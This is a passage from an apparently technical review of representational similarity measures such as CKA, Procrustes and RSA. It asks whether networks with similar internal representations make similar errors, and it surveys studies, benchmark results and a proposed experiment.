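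Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive formulas for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error in a two-layer linear network, where the output is W₂W₁x for an input x. The hidden layer can contain information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ ignores it or cancels it out, so the hidden representations can take almost any shape. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, they found weights with minimal error whose hidden representations formed an elephant when plotted. They also let the weights of several networks wander among the best solutions and compared the hidden layers with RSA. The scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

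They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. None of its predictions on the training images changed.

Two networks that compute the same function can even have a CKA near zero. Replacing a hidden unit with several identical copies doesn't change the output if the copies split its outgoing weights. Suppose a layer needs two uncorrelated units of equal variance. Network E has m copies of the first and one copy of the second, while network F has one copy of the first and m copies of the second. Their CKA is 2m / (m² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. *Contravariance Theory* proves that such duplication can make the similarity tables of equivalent networks arbitrarily different.

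### What could restore the link

These constructions are possible, but training may rarely produce such networks. Braun and colleagues found that if a network's weights are as small as possible overall, the hidden layer's table of similarities depends only on the training data, so two such networks trained on the same data have a CKA of 1. The same is true if the hidden activations and the readout weights are jointly as small as possible, though the two conditions generally lead to different tables.

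Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into these constrained solutions, whereas good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Under the researchers' noise model, the expected error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights. This sum is 177 for A and 17,208 for C, because C's readout multiplies any small error in its second unit by 130. Training often favors small weights, so it may be unlikely to produce a network like C, but Braun and colleagues caution against assuming that this tendency always holds.

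*Contravariance Theory* makes the strongest case for a link between similar internals and similar errors. It considers networks that have no redundant units and solve a task that requires every unit. If the last layers of two such networks match up to an affine map, then, except in rare cases, the units of their earlier layers also match one to one, apart from their scale. A hard enough task would then leave little room for different internals. But it is unknown whether real trained networks meet these conditions, and the paper leaves the question to future work. In Transformers, the one-to-one match covers units inside each block but not the residual stream, the running sum that every block adds to, from which researchers usually read activations.

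### Similar internals, different answers

High similarity doesn't guarantee the same answers either, because a model's answer can depend on a direction with little variance. Suppose models G and H both answer "yes" when unit 2 is positive:

| Input | Unit 1, both models | Unit 2, model G | Unit 2, model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

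The models disagree on inputs 3 and 4. If G is always right, H does no better than guessing. Yet their CKA is 0.9999, and their nearest-neighbor overlap at k = 1 is 1. Their Procrustes similarity, the cosine between the two centered tables after the best rotation, is 0.99. Only CCA is low, with a mean correlation of 0.5, because it gives both units equal weight.

Ding and colleagues explain why Procrustes distance detects small components better than CKA. A component one-tenth the size of another counts for one ten-thousandth as much in CKA but one-hundredth as much in Procrustes distance. This is why G and H fall short of a perfect score by 0.0001 on CKA and by 0.01 on Procrustes similarity.

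Scores close enough to 1 still provide a guarantee. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) derives bounds that connect Procrustes distance to the average difference between what linear decoders can read from two models. Almudévar and Ortega tested a similar claim with their own similarity measure. As it approached 1, so did the probability that two representations gave nearly equal accuracy (a ratio above 0.95). Many pairs with low similarity also had nearly equal accuracy. But equal accuracy does not mean shared errors, since two models can each miss 20 of 100 questions without missing any of the same ones.

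### Testing scores against accuracy

Ding and colleagues measured how well three scores track accuracy. They collected sets of representations and took the most accurate one in each set as a reference. For every other representation, they recorded its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. The accuracy was either that of a simple classifier trained on the layer or that of the whole model on a difficult test. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and gap, with two values where there were two tasks:

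| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed, BERT | Two sentence tasks | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.76, 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed, BERT | Movie reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading questions | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Questions on antonyms; on numbers | 0.24, 0.07 | 0.23, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.03 |
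| Layer and seed, image networks | Two image tasks | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.51, 0.37 | not computed |
| Seed, image networks | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

No measure was best in every comparison, although Procrustes was usually close to the best. For separately trained models, the choice of measure matters less than what varied between the representations compared. Correlations were highest when comparing different layers or damaged representations, where accuracy differs a lot for obvious reasons. They were lowest when comparing whole models trained from different starting points.

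Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases to be predictable, or that accounting for two sources of randomness at once is harder. A gap in accuracy is also a crude summary of how two models' behavior differs. A similarity measure could predict which questions the models answer differently without predicting the gap in their accuracy.

### The ReSi benchmark

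The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with behavior, using ten models that differ only in their training seed. One test uses gaps in accuracy, and the other uses differences between outputs on individual inputs. Three more check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained differently: on partly random labels, on data with a planted clue to the label, or on altered copies of the inputs. The last checks whether a measure scores neighboring layers as more alike than distant ones.

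The next table shows the two behavioral tests for one model and dataset of each kind. The values are rank correlations, and higher values mean the measure tracks behavior better. An output difference here is the difference between two models' probabilities for the possible labels.

| Measure | Accuracy gap: graphs | Accuracy gap: language | Accuracy gap: images | Output difference: graphs | Output difference: language | Output difference: images |
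|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap (Jaccard) | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Best of all 24 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Most measures track individual outputs better than they track accuracy. The last row is somewhat inflated because the best of 24 scores is partly due to luck.

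The language column for output differences comes closest to a test of shared errors. It compares BERT models that classify movie reviews as positive or negative. With only two possible answers, the number of shared errors follows from the models' accuracies and how often they disagree. If two models each misjudge 10 of 100 reviews and disagree on 8, they must both be wrong on the same 6. A measure that predicted disagreement would therefore also predict shared errors between equally accurate models. The best measure's correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the variation in rank, and CKA's correlation of 0.48 accounts for a little under a quarter. But these models share an architecture and a training recipe, and the test compared their probabilities, not their final answers.

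Across all six tests, the best measures differed by field. CKA ranked first for language, followed by distance correlation, which compares the two models' tables of distances. Neighbor-based measures ranked first for images and graphs, and Procrustes was in the top half in all three fields. To track differences in output, however, Klabunde and colleagues recommend distance correlation for language, the Jaccard overlap for images and RSA for graphs. A measure with a good average rank can also do badly on a test that matters for errors. In the planted-clue test, CKA separated the groups perfectly for the image and graph models in the table, but for BERT it scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect, and no measure exceeded 0.64. This matters because models that rely on the same misleading clue will fail together when it misleads them.

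ReSi compares only the last hidden layer, which is one step from the output, so the link between similar internals and similar behavior might be weaker for earlier layers.

### Language models that play games together

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* covers far more varied language models, but it measures cooperation and originality instead of errors. It pairs 23 open-weight models from eight families with each other and with themselves, giving 276 pairs. The researchers averaged CKA over all pairs of layers and had the models play eight games. They then fitted a regression that accounted for how well each model generally does.

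Four games rewarded cooperation. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. The most similar pair made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair. Similar pairs also earned more in games about contributing to a common pot and dividing a dollar. The effect was much smaller in a contest to guess two-thirds of the average number, where a partner's habits matter less because the best strategy is always to choose zero.

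The other four games were creative tasks, in which two models shared ideas and then each wrote a text, such as a haiku. More similar models produced fewer distinct texts, but quality showed no clear trend. These results held after the researchers controlled for gaps in general ability, model size, family and shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). CKA in the first third of the layers was most strongly related to the results. The researchers suggest that similar models may share basic associations between words and meanings.

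This is good evidence that CKA is related to some kinds of behavior across different language models. Shared word associations could plausibly lead two models to choose the same tempting wrong answer, but the researchers did not test this. They used each model's overall score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only to control for ability, and did not compare which questions the models missed. They also note that CKA's relationship with behavior could weaken or reverse in other settings.

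### Direct tests of shared errors

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues remark that little work has examined how representational and behavioral similarity are related. No published study appears to report how well a representational measure predicts which pairs of separately trained language models share the most errors. The closest is by Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models from eight families. For each of the 91 pairs, they sorted the questions by the models' answers and computed CKA separately on each group:

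| Questions on which the two models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Were both right | 0.897 |
| Were both wrong | 0.959 |
| Were right in one case and wrong in the other | 0.935 |

CKA was higher where the models disagreed, the opposite of what we would expect if similar internals simply led to similar errors. It was also higher on hard questions (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics questions. Usama and Chang conclude that models process their inputs alike but reason differently.

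The experiment cannot settle whether similar models share errors, because it compares groups of questions within each pair of models. Settling this would require comparing pairs to see whether those with higher CKA are wrong together more often. The groups' scores also aren't directly comparable, because the groups differ in size and content and the study used raw CKA, which has a higher chance level for smaller groups. Even a high raw score can mean little. In the study's controls, untrained networks, which cannot answer any question, had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models.

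To test more directly whether activations carry shared information about errors, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. They then applied it to a second model, where it predicted successes and failures with 66% accuracy, about 3 points better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome.

*Exploring new ways* (2023) trained new image classifiers with a penalty that made their features at an intermediate layer hard to predict from an existing model's by linear regression. This lowered error consistency between the models by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but that was enough to make the combined models slightly more accurate. Internals therefore seem to have some effect on errors, but a large change at one layer has a small effect. The later layers may compensate for part of the change.

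### The missing experiment

Tieman and Markou found that compression distance was weakly related to shared errors, and their design would also work with a representational measure. Researchers would choose a few dozen models with public weights from different developers. For every pair, they would compute debiased CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap at fixed relative depths, using texts unrelated to the test questions. They would then measure each pair's shared wrong answers, corrected for chance, on a benchmark whose answer key people had checked. Finally, they would correlate representational similarity with shared errors across pairs, controlling for accuracy, developer and common ancestry.

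Uncertainty estimates have to come from resampling models, because pairs that share a model are not independent. The 253 pairs formed by 23 models give far less information than 253 independent observations would. A separate control for embedding and compression distance would show whether activations contain any information that the models' texts don't.

The game study already produced CKA scores for 23 open models on four sets of prompts, so testing whether similar internals mean similar errors would mainly require each model's answers to a suitable benchmark.

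Even a clear correlation between internal similarity and error similarity might arise only because shared training data increases both. Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks with a controlled amount of overlap in their data, which offers a way to separate these effects. Repeating that experiment and recording errors alongside CKA would show whether, among pairs with the same overlap, those with more similar representations also share more mistakes.
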